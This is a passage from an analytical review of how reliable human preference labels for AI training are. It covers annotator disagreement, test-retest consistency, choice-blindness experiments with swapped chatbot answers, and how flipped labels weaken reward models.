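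The choice of pairs also affects the estimate. The researchers dropped pairs at random so that each proposal appeared in at most ten, and agreement ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped. Of the 92 correct answers, 38 come from one person's preferences.

A test needs correct answers, so it is reasonable for the benchmark to use only questions on which experts can give them. Because of this selection, it would be a mistake to quote 77% as the rate at which experts agree about new research ideas. The best AI model in the study, Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time.

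*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of choices that come up in long AI tasks, reports that human reviewers supported its answer in 170 of 172 cases (98.8%). This excludes cases where a reviewer had no clear preference, and the reviewers already knew how each choice had turned out. If two reviewers each judged all 100 questions, as seems likely from the numbers, 28 judgments are missing. Counting those as not supporting the answer would lower the figure to 85%.

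Preference datasets can hide disagreement in the same way. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs that annotators disagreed on most, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them before they could study the disagreement.

### Stable averages from divided people

As in the valuation surveys, preferences about chatbot answers can be stable on average while individual judgments vary widely. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people would prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and inserted the same advertisement at the front, early in the answer, late in the answer or at the end. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions two at a time and could choose either one or a tie, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without the label.

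The researchers scored each position with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, with the four scores adding up to 1. To test reliability, they randomly split the conversations in half, calculated the scores in each half, and correlated the two sets. They then applied the standard correction for halving the data, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which turns a correlation of 0.95 into 0.97. Over 100 random splits, this split-half reliability was 0.975 for overall preference with the label and 0.966 without it.

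The scores imply much less agreement about any single comparison. Without the label, late placement scored 0.352, the end 0.281 and the front 0.132. Leaving ties aside, the model predicts that people choose late over front 73% of the time (0.352 / (0.352 + 0.132)) and late over end 56% of the time. Two judgments picked at random from different conversations would therefore match about 60% of the time on late against front and 51% on late against end.

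Each half of the data contains 129 comparisons of late with front. An average based on that many judgments is typically off by about four percentage points, so late will almost certainly be well ahead in both halves.

The dataset keeps only one annotation for each comparison, so it can't show how often two people would agree about the same conversation. They might agree more than 60% of the time, since some advertisements may clearly fit better in one place. A model that the researchers trained on these preferences predicted only 51% to 56% of individual judgments across all six questions, with three options to choose from. A better model might predict more of them, so these figures are not a limit on how predictable people are.

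The reliability figure is also less general than it looks. It compares only four numbers, one for each position, and the front was likely to come last anyway. The researchers divided the conversations rather than the annotators, so the same twelve people could contribute to both halves. A different twelve might have ranked the positions differently. The ranking also changed when the advertisement was labelled, with the end moving above late placement.

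*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of annotators can change how AI systems rank. When developers rank systems by majority vote, some items depend on a single vote, and removing that annotator can change the result. If two systems are nearly tied, a few such changes can reverse their order. The paper proposes a method that estimates how strict or careless each annotator is and gives partial credit when the verdict is uncertain. In the paper's tests, this method produced more stable rankings than majority vote. However, it assumes that every answer has one true level of quality, so it would treat someone with different values as an unreliable judge.

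### Whether to preserve disagreement or reduce it

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that dataset builders should preserve disagreement for its own sake, even when doing so does not improve a model's accuracy. Annotators differ in how much they care about accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone, and the researchers regard these differences as expressions of human values. When a dataset keeps only one label per item, chatbots trained on it can influence the decisions and political beliefs of people whose preferences were left out.

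Xu and colleagues propose that developers recruit annotators as carefully as pollsters recruit respondents, publish each person's judgments, and collect ratings and written comments alongside comparisons. Where a system has to give one answer, it could record the opposing views, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions. They accept that this costs more, and that telling real variation from error is difficult in practice.

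Their definition of variation worth keeping includes disagreement caused by an ambiguous task, which weakens the argument. Two annotators who disagree because one pictured a frightened patient and the other a nurse may have the same values, and a clearer question would serve them both. Similarly, the TASTE researchers who found a proposal confusing would presumably have preferred a better-written proposal to having their confusion preserved in the data.

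Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue for reducing disagreement caused by poor task design. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions, and a small pilot study in which researchers check whether better wording would remove each disagreement. How much disagreement researchers should try to remove depends on the task. When annotators count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, any disagreement means someone made a mistake, but when they identify sexist language, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, so researchers should expect and keep some disagreement.

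Kraus and Kroll also warn against instructions that are too precise. They describe a study of television violence at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose designers concentrated on getting annotators to agree. Agreement was high, but the study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. The near-perfect kappas in *EmbodiSafety* could be misleading in the same way if its checks leave out something that people care about in a robot.

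The two positions overlap. Xu and colleagues also want better guidelines to remove careless mistakes, and Kraus and Kroll want to keep disagreements that come from people's beliefs. A developer could satisfy most of both positions by writing instructions that clarify the question without dictating which answer to prefer. For example, telling annotators to "judge these answers for a patient with no medical training" removes an ambiguity, but telling them to "prefer the shorter answer" replaces their preferences with the developer's.

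Publishing individual judgments is worthwhile under either view, because researchers can always combine them later but can't recover them from an average.

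## The same annotator rating the same AI answer twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of chatbots that remember their users, is one of the few studies that have asked annotators to compare the same two chatbot answers on two different days. Each comparison used a question the participant had previously asked ChatGPT. A chatbot answered it twice, once with notes about the participant's life and once without. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer written with the notes suggested noon, when that participant tends to be most productive. The participant much preferred the other answer, which suggested two blocks of work at no fixed time.

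Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, with their first choices hidden.

| First preference | Same answer favoured again | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 61% to 87% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41% to 77% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57% to 79% |

The standard error of the overall figure is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 75), or 5.4 percentage points, and the interval extends about two standard errors either way. This treats the 75 comparisons as independent, but they came from only ten people, who probably differ in how consistent they are. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to between 54% and 82%.

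Random choices would have produced less than 50% agreement, because participants could also call two answers about the same, as they did in 18% of the judgments in the full dataset. Someone choosing at random on the second day, with the same share of ties, would have picked the answer they had preferred on the first day about 41% of the time. The participants therefore had some real preferences, but they also changed many of their judgments. The sample is large enough to support both conclusions, but too small to show whether they were any more consistent than Converse's voters, 65% of whom took the same side two years apart.

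The 68.0% may also be slightly too high for the dataset as a whole. Strong preferences made up 61% of the retested comparisons, but only 43% (291 of 673) of the judgments the researchers kept that favoured one answer. With the dataset's mix, overall agreement would be about 65%.

The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. But a model could exceed the retest figure. Leaving ties aside, 73.9% agreement implies a response stability of about 85%, and a model could reach that accuracy.

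### Strong and slight preferences

Strong preferences were 15 points more stable than slight ones, with a confidence interval from −7 to +37 points. If strength made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take around 150 comparisons of each kind, or four times as much data overall.

Other evidence makes the link more plausible. People wavered more between kidney patients they valued almost equally, and Kiley's steady respondents chose "strongly" options far more often than the vacillating ones. The memory study offers some indirect support, because its reward model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident. If each answer is an independent random draw weighted by the person's leaning, a model can be that accurate only when people would repeat their own choices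 at least 80% of the time (0.888² + 0.112²). That quarter has only about 73 comparisons, but it suggests that some preferences about AI answers are much more stable than the average.

An annotator's behaviour may also reveal a weak preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read two answers before choosing between them. Annotators who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, but rereading was more common among annotators who agreed. These results concern agreement between people, so they don't show that the hesitant annotators would have chosen differently a second time.

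Developers could give slight preferences less weight rather than exclude them, as the memory researchers did. If we ignore ties again, 58.6% agreement implies a stability of about 71%, so a slight preference still matches the person's usual choice more often than not. In the Bradley-Terry model, 71% corresponds to a score difference of 0.9 and 85% to 1.7. On these very uncertain figures, a slight preference reflects about half as large a difference as a strong one.

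People may be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were in meaning, in form and overall. Some rated the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, and the researchers describe their ratings as highly stable. That stability may not extend to preference ratings, because a reader can see that two texts are alike without knowing which is better.

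### Looking for repeats in existing data

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated similar material twice. They argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine annotators' answers without first checking whether those answers express preferences at all.

One of the datasets was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Participants typed an opening question, received up to four answers from different chatbots, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a hidden score from 1 to 100. As the conversation continued, participants rated two answers at a time from the chatbot they had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale is more demanding than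 a simple choice and adds some noise.

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of requests to an AI, not of answers. In it, 100 Americans rated how harmful each of 150 requests was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly the typical spread of such differences in both datasets.

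| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages are far apart, more likely because they come from different sets of pairs than because the first counts every pair equally and the second counts every person equally, however few pairs that person rated. In a check with the same 0.9 cutoff, the researchers report 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits that larger set much better.

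The larger set probably consists mostly of different chatbots' answers to the same question, rated side by side, rather than repeat ratings of one answer. PRISM has about 30,000 answers to 8,011 opening questions, which makes roughly 42,000 pairs of answers to the same question, close to the size of the larger set. Someone who gives a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 is expressing a preference, which the slider was meant to record. If most of the pairs are of this kind, the 56.4% is almost no evidence about whether people contradict themselves.

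The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests. One researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first request asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The second should be rated more harmful, and on average it was, by 23 points. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" responses came from people who rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected.

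Ghafouri and colleagues avoid this with a stricter count. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent requests, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between requests that are not equivalent. That leaves 78 of the 673, or 11.6%.

Even the equivalent pairs may not have seemed equivalent to annotators. In one pair, both requests asked for ways to run a nuclear reactor dangerously. The first was about overriding its controls and ignoring alarms, and the second was about maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdowns. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this difference to the wording, because they consider the content identical. But annotators as a group also rated the second less harmful (64.7 on average, compared with 79.6 for the first), perhaps because maximising output sounds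 like a legitimate aim.

Li and colleagues had used an AI model to write 11 versions of each original request at different levels of harm, and kept at most two. Some similar pairs may therefore differ by design. A gap of 100 points is still hard to explain by a small difference in meaning, although an annotator who briefly confused the ends of the scale could have produced it.

### Four types of response

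Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response, each with its own test and remedy. They applied the scheme to 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to identical answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt.

| Type | What the answer reflects | Proposed test | Proposed remedy | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Repeat the item in another session | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
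| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at the time | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Carelessness, confusion or a different reading of the criteria | Change the order; compare how groups interpret the criteria | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | Check that the answer survives repetition and rewording | Use it for training | 1 (2%) |

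In the best-known case, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same annotator rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would produce such scores. One annotator gave 87 and 54 to a cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, since a reader might find the answer balanced one moment and evasive the next. They classified ratings of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question as a measurement artifact.

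The researchers sorted the 44 cases by reading the content and judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it, not by using the proposed tests. All 44 had failed the same test, repetition. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with 7 of the 8 factual answers. The researchers take the strong link between content and type as evidence for their scheme, but they had assigned the type partly by looking at the content.

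The 57% is also not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because a case was included only if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out everybody who gave the same answer nearly the same score twice. Trivial exchanges are probably also overrepresented, because the answers had to be identical and a chatbot is much more likely to repeat a greeting word for word than a paragraph about abortion. Each case is a pair of scores, so the greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

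Some of these ratings may have simpler explanations. Four of the nine PRISM examples the researchers describe include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, a few of these scores may come from people who never moved it. Participants also rated answers next to others, so a plain greeting could have scored well beside a worse reply and badly beside a friendlier one. In later turns they saw two answers from the same chatbot, so some of the identical answers may have appeared side by side. Someone who scored two identical answers differently on the same screen was probably not paying attention, so the difference is weak evidence about whether their preferences last.

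The four types are still useful as a list of possible explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that repetition alone cannot always separate the first two types and misses people who consistently misread the criteria.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects developers' final labels. They report that more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators gave lower harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65). Removing the inconsistent annotators reportedly raises the average rating by 13.2 points and reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. If these findings are right, ordinary averaging would make AI systems too permissive.

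The measure behind these results does not use repeated answers. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected among the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

A ratio of 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within the theme as across requests in general. But ratings within a theme should vary, because PluriHarms contains requests at many levels of harm. It is sensible to give a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to one about concealing it, but doing so raises a person's ratio. Someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 95 gets a low ratio. The negative correlation may therefore mean only that people who judge requests by their topic are stricter than people who judge them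 by their details.

The top of the scale can contribute to the correlation as well. Suppose a strict rater gives every request 30 points more than a lenient rater does, up to the maximum of 100:

| | Five requests on a serious theme | Five milder requests | Ratio for the serious theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.38 |
| Strict rater | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.17 |

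Neither rater makes any errors, but the strict one appears more than twice as consistent because three ratings are at the scale's maximum. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for only part of this. If the milder requests also formed a theme, the strict rater would have the higher ratio there, 0.53 against 0.38. The share of the −0.65 that comes from the scale's limit therefore depends on how many themes are serious.

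The researchers' analysis suggests that the ratio depends more on the requests than on the annotators. After adjusting for annotators' backgrounds, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators for about a ninth. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers cannot screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. However, the results are equally consistent with some themes containing a wider range of requests.

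The effect of filtering also looks smaller than reported. The 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated a request above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% may come from adding the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but no developer would apply both filters at once.

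Even 11.3% should be compared with the result of removing half the annotators at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, whose verdicts change easily. If 52 of 100 people rate a request above 50, removing 50 of the 100 at random gives the other side a majority more than a quarter of the time.

A changed verdict also doesn't show that the new verdict is better. If the people removed hold more permissive views, filtering turns a mixed group into a stricter one, and the result is presented as an improvement in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering on their measure produces better reward models.

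Li and colleagues found evidence that differences between annotators are partly systematic. They gave the AI model GPT-4.1 the ratings for 100 of the requests and had it predict a person's ratings for the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points when the examples were that person's own ratings, and by 25.4 points when they were group averages. A person's own ratings could not have improved the predictions unless they reflected something lasting about that person. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning whether a person tends to give high or low numbers, which need not reflect their values.

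### Inattention, noise models and cost

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues address is that careless annotators explain the results, so developers need only better attention checks. They answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass such checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that inconsistency varies with content and wording. This is a good argument against blaming a few bad annotators, but it doesn't rule out ordinary lapses. Someone can pass every check and still misread one request in 150, especially a technical one about reactors.

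A second objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They reply that the same 75% could also come from a reaction to wording or position, which a developer would not want a chatbot to learn. This argument is sound and does not depend on their data. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that tend towards permissiveness, but the evidence for that tendency is the −0.65 correlation, which may not reflect errors at all.

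Others object that existing methods work well enough because errors average out over many judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that errors shared by many annotators do not average out. They concede that it is still an open question how common such errors are and how much they affect finished models. They also limit their claim to ambiguous or value-laden questions, and expect annotators to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

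The last objection is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of testing:

| Level | What developers add | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Repeats of 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between | 5 to 10% |
| Targeted | Reworded versions of 10 to 15% of items as well | 15 to 25% |
| Research | Repeats of 20 to 30% of items after one or two weeks, reworded items and interviews | 50% or more |

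In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250.

The light version would be worth the effort for measuring a whole dataset. With 500 repeats and a true retest agreement of 68%, the estimate would usually fall within about four percentage points of the true figure. It is much less useful for judging individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but on 20 repeats a person with a true agreement of 68% could easily score from 47% to 89%. A developer who dropped everyone below 60% would lose many annotators who were at least as consistent as those who stayed.

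## Annotators who did not notice that their choice had been swapped

Within seconds of someone making a choice, researchers can also test how firmly that person holds the preference. They present the rejected option as the chosen one and see whether the person objects. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the term "choice blindness". The experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times per person used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People objected immediately to 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and to no more than 26% including later reports.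 They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn.

People notice more swaps when the subject is a moral opinion, but they still miss many. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid government surveillance of email seemed to have wanted to permit it. Participants corrected 41% of the reversals immediately, but 69% of participants accepted at least one, and 53% argued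 clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. They noticed reversals more often when their ratings were strong, but still missed 31% when they had chosen an end of the scale.

Before Sweden's 2010 election, members of the same research group altered people's answers to a political questionnaire. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions then moved 16 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift. It also found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change,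 so the original answer had left some trace.

### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people comparing chatbot answers. Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page displayed the chosen answer and asked for a written justification, but four of these pages showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one." The other answer was no longer visible.

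Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. Wu sorted the justifications for the other 182 swaps into three kinds.

| Justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap detected | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Accepted: refers to the substituted answer | 42 (21%) | Praise for a clear list of steps that only the substituted answer contained |
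| Recall: refers to the original answer | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus's aims that only the original answer contained |
| Generic: could refer to either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

In Wu's main example of acceptance, a participant chose between two answers to why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant picked the one explaining that Venus shines brightly in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and sun, but did not explain the name. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the part about brightness.

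This was the least common of the three kinds. Among the missed swaps where the justification clearly matched one answer, 62% matched the answer the person had actually chosen. These participants seem to have remembered what they liked, and may hardly have looked at the new page. Wu reports this sorting only for swapped pairs, so it is unclear how often justifications for unswapped pairs would also seem to match the wrong answer.

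The 9% is a strict count, because the AI models that classified the justifications counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the wrong answer was being shown. Someone who only criticised the substituted answer counted as having missed the swap. In a questionnaire after the task, nine of the 39 people who had pointed out no swaps described what had happened. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

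### What a missed swap means

People who miss a swap may never have had a preference. Hall and colleagues considered this explanation for their moral survey but found it hard to accept, because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no real view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Several other explanations are possible, and they can all be true at once.

People may miss a swap because they have forgotten which option they chose. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested this by having 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then moving three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. When later told that some ratings were false, they recalled their exact original rating for 52% of the changes they had noticed and 43% of those they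 had missed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the false rating only 3% of the time. Some may have rated the face again rather than remembered their rating, but that would still mean the swap had not changed their evaluation. Wu's participants may have had more trouble remembering, since they had to recall which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred.

People may also notice and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped each person's choice eight times. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the swaps, they correctly identified 83% of those they had not reported, with few false alarms. On the first swap, when nobody had reason to be suspicious, 10 people objected and 31 identified it afterwards. Of the ten who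 never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they pressed the wrong key.

In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. They probably did not notice many of the unreported swaps, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened after swaps, including those they did not report, which suggests surprise.

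A paid crowdworker has even less reason to object. The page presents the substituted answer as the worker's own choice and asks for a justification, and the simplest response is to assume a misclick and justify the answer shown. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people can trust what they seem to have done over what they wanted. Participants rejected an outcome they had wanted when they appeared to have reached it through the wrong action.

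A third possibility is that annotators who missed a swap had only slightly preferred the answer they chose. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people reported swaps more often when they had been confident in their choice. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close calls or matters of taste. Someone who finds two answers almost equally good has little reason not to defend the other one. Wu did not report how strongly participants preferred each answer, so we cannot check whether the missed swaps were mostly close calls.

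The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data. The swap came after the click, so the recorded choice was still the participant's own, and nobody swaps answers in ordinary labelling. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but keep quiet produce the same corrupted training signal as people who don't notice, but that would be true only if the software had recorded the wrong answer. The experiment does suggest that annotators would miss many recording errors if developers asked them to check their own labels. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback that changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples and went undiscovered for months.

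The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people would choose the same answer again. Testing that would have required showing them both answers a second time, which Wu lists as future work.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels by training two reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. DeBERTa has 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gemma-2-2B has 2 billion. Wu tested both models on another 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

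The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the answers people chose and those they rejected. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, while it took 32.6% to halve it for Gemma, the larger model. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen answer higher, changed much less.

| Labels flipped at random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
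|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Test pairs on which the preferred answer changed | 11% | 20% | 44% |

Random errors are worst when they flip 50% of the labels, because each label is then no more informative than a coin toss and there is nothing to learn from it.

These percentages are in addition to errors already in the data. Wu estimates the existing noise at 10 to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If all the disagreement between them were noise and both groups erred equally often, each group's error rate would be about 25%.

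### Why accuracy hides the damage

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give a formula that helps explain the difference. If a share *p* of people would choose answer A and a share *ε* of labels are flipped, the share of labels favouring A becomes

(1 − *ε*) × *p* + *ε* × (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to three pairs of answers, with 20% of the labels flipped, and converts the shares to Bradley-Terry score differences.

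| Share who prefer A | Score difference | Share of labels for A after flips | Score difference after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |

The score differences shrink by 40% to 59%, but A stays ahead in every row. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, the majority's favourite stays ahead. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so with unlimited data it would not fall. By the same arithmetic, the score difference halves when 15% of labels are flipped for a pair that divides people 95% to 5%, and when nearly 25% are flipped for a pair that divides them almost evenly. DeBERTa's 16.3% falls within that range, and Gemma was less affected than the formula predicts.

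With limited data, some pairs do change order, but most of these changes don't show up in accuracy either. At 10% corruption, the preferred answer changed on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because the model went from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

The losses also look small because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. The model started at about 67%, only 17 points above that, so the 4.5 points it lost at 30% corruption were about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar proportional loss for models trained on graded preferences when half of the labels were arbitrary. Their average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, and with entirely arbitrary labels it was 53.2%.

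A smaller margin is not harmful in itself, because a developer could restore it by doubling all the scores. However, this would also double the errors, which are already larger relative to the real differences between answers. The margin can also matter for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a reward model's scores was strongly correlated with how much a chatbot improved, while accuracy on its own sometimes was not.

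### Flipping close calls

Real errors are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Wu therefore flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins (the clear cases) or those with the smallest (the close calls). Flipping the clear cases left the reward signal largely intact, with DeBERTa's preferred answer changing on 23% of test pairs. Flipping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal and changed the preferred answer on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when every label was random.

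Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. In Bradley-Terry training, each label changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. A label has a weight of 0.05 if the model already gave the chosen answer a 95% chance, and 0.5 if it gave each answer 50%. Clear cases also tend to repeat the same lesson, such as preferring a polite answer to an insult, while close calls can teach finer distinctions between good answers.

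This explanation is incomplete, because the same rule gives the largest weight, 0.95, to a wrong label on a clear case. And if people value two answers equally, flipping the label does no harm, since the original choice was random. On this reasoning, flipping the labels on clear cases should have done more damage.

Part of the answer may be that these were close calls for a model but not necessarily for people. Suppose two answers are equally fluent but one gives the wrong date for a battle. A small reward model may score them almost equally, while an annotator who knows the date firmly prefers the correct answer. That label can teach the model something it has not learned, and flipping it teaches the opposite. This could explain why flipping the close calls was so harmful, but not why flipping the clearest 30% of labels had so little effect. Wu does not say how the margins were calculated,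 so the result needs repeating before developers rely on it.

The test also introduces more errors than annotators are likely to make by chance. Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, but an annotator with no preference would match the original label about half the time. In the chatbot-memory study, annotators repeated even slight preferences more often than not. They would get nearly all the close pairs wrong only if they shared a bias, such as always favouring the longer of two similar answers.

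*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies labeling errors that are closer to ordinary noise. Its researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, in which errors are most common on close calls, and 33.6% of the labels were wrong. The trend they had predicted from theory still appeared, although the fit was slightly looser, and they suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons. Chance errors on close calls may therefore mainly increase the amount of data needed.

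Some developers avoid the problem by leaving out close comparisons. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that dropping pairs labelled as equal improved the training of simulated robots, though those labels came from an AI model.

### From reward models to chatbots

To test whether bad labels lead to worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. Selection raised this score by 0.335 when the labels were unflipped, but the gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50% corruption.

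The zero is expected from labels that contain no information. The 0.335 is probably too high, because the judge was the same reward model it was judging, or at least one trained on the same labels. Wu also points out that the highest score from every reward model rose with the number of answers, even at 50% corruption. This has to happen even if the scores are random, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first. It is still a useful warning to developers who judge progress by the reward model's own scores.

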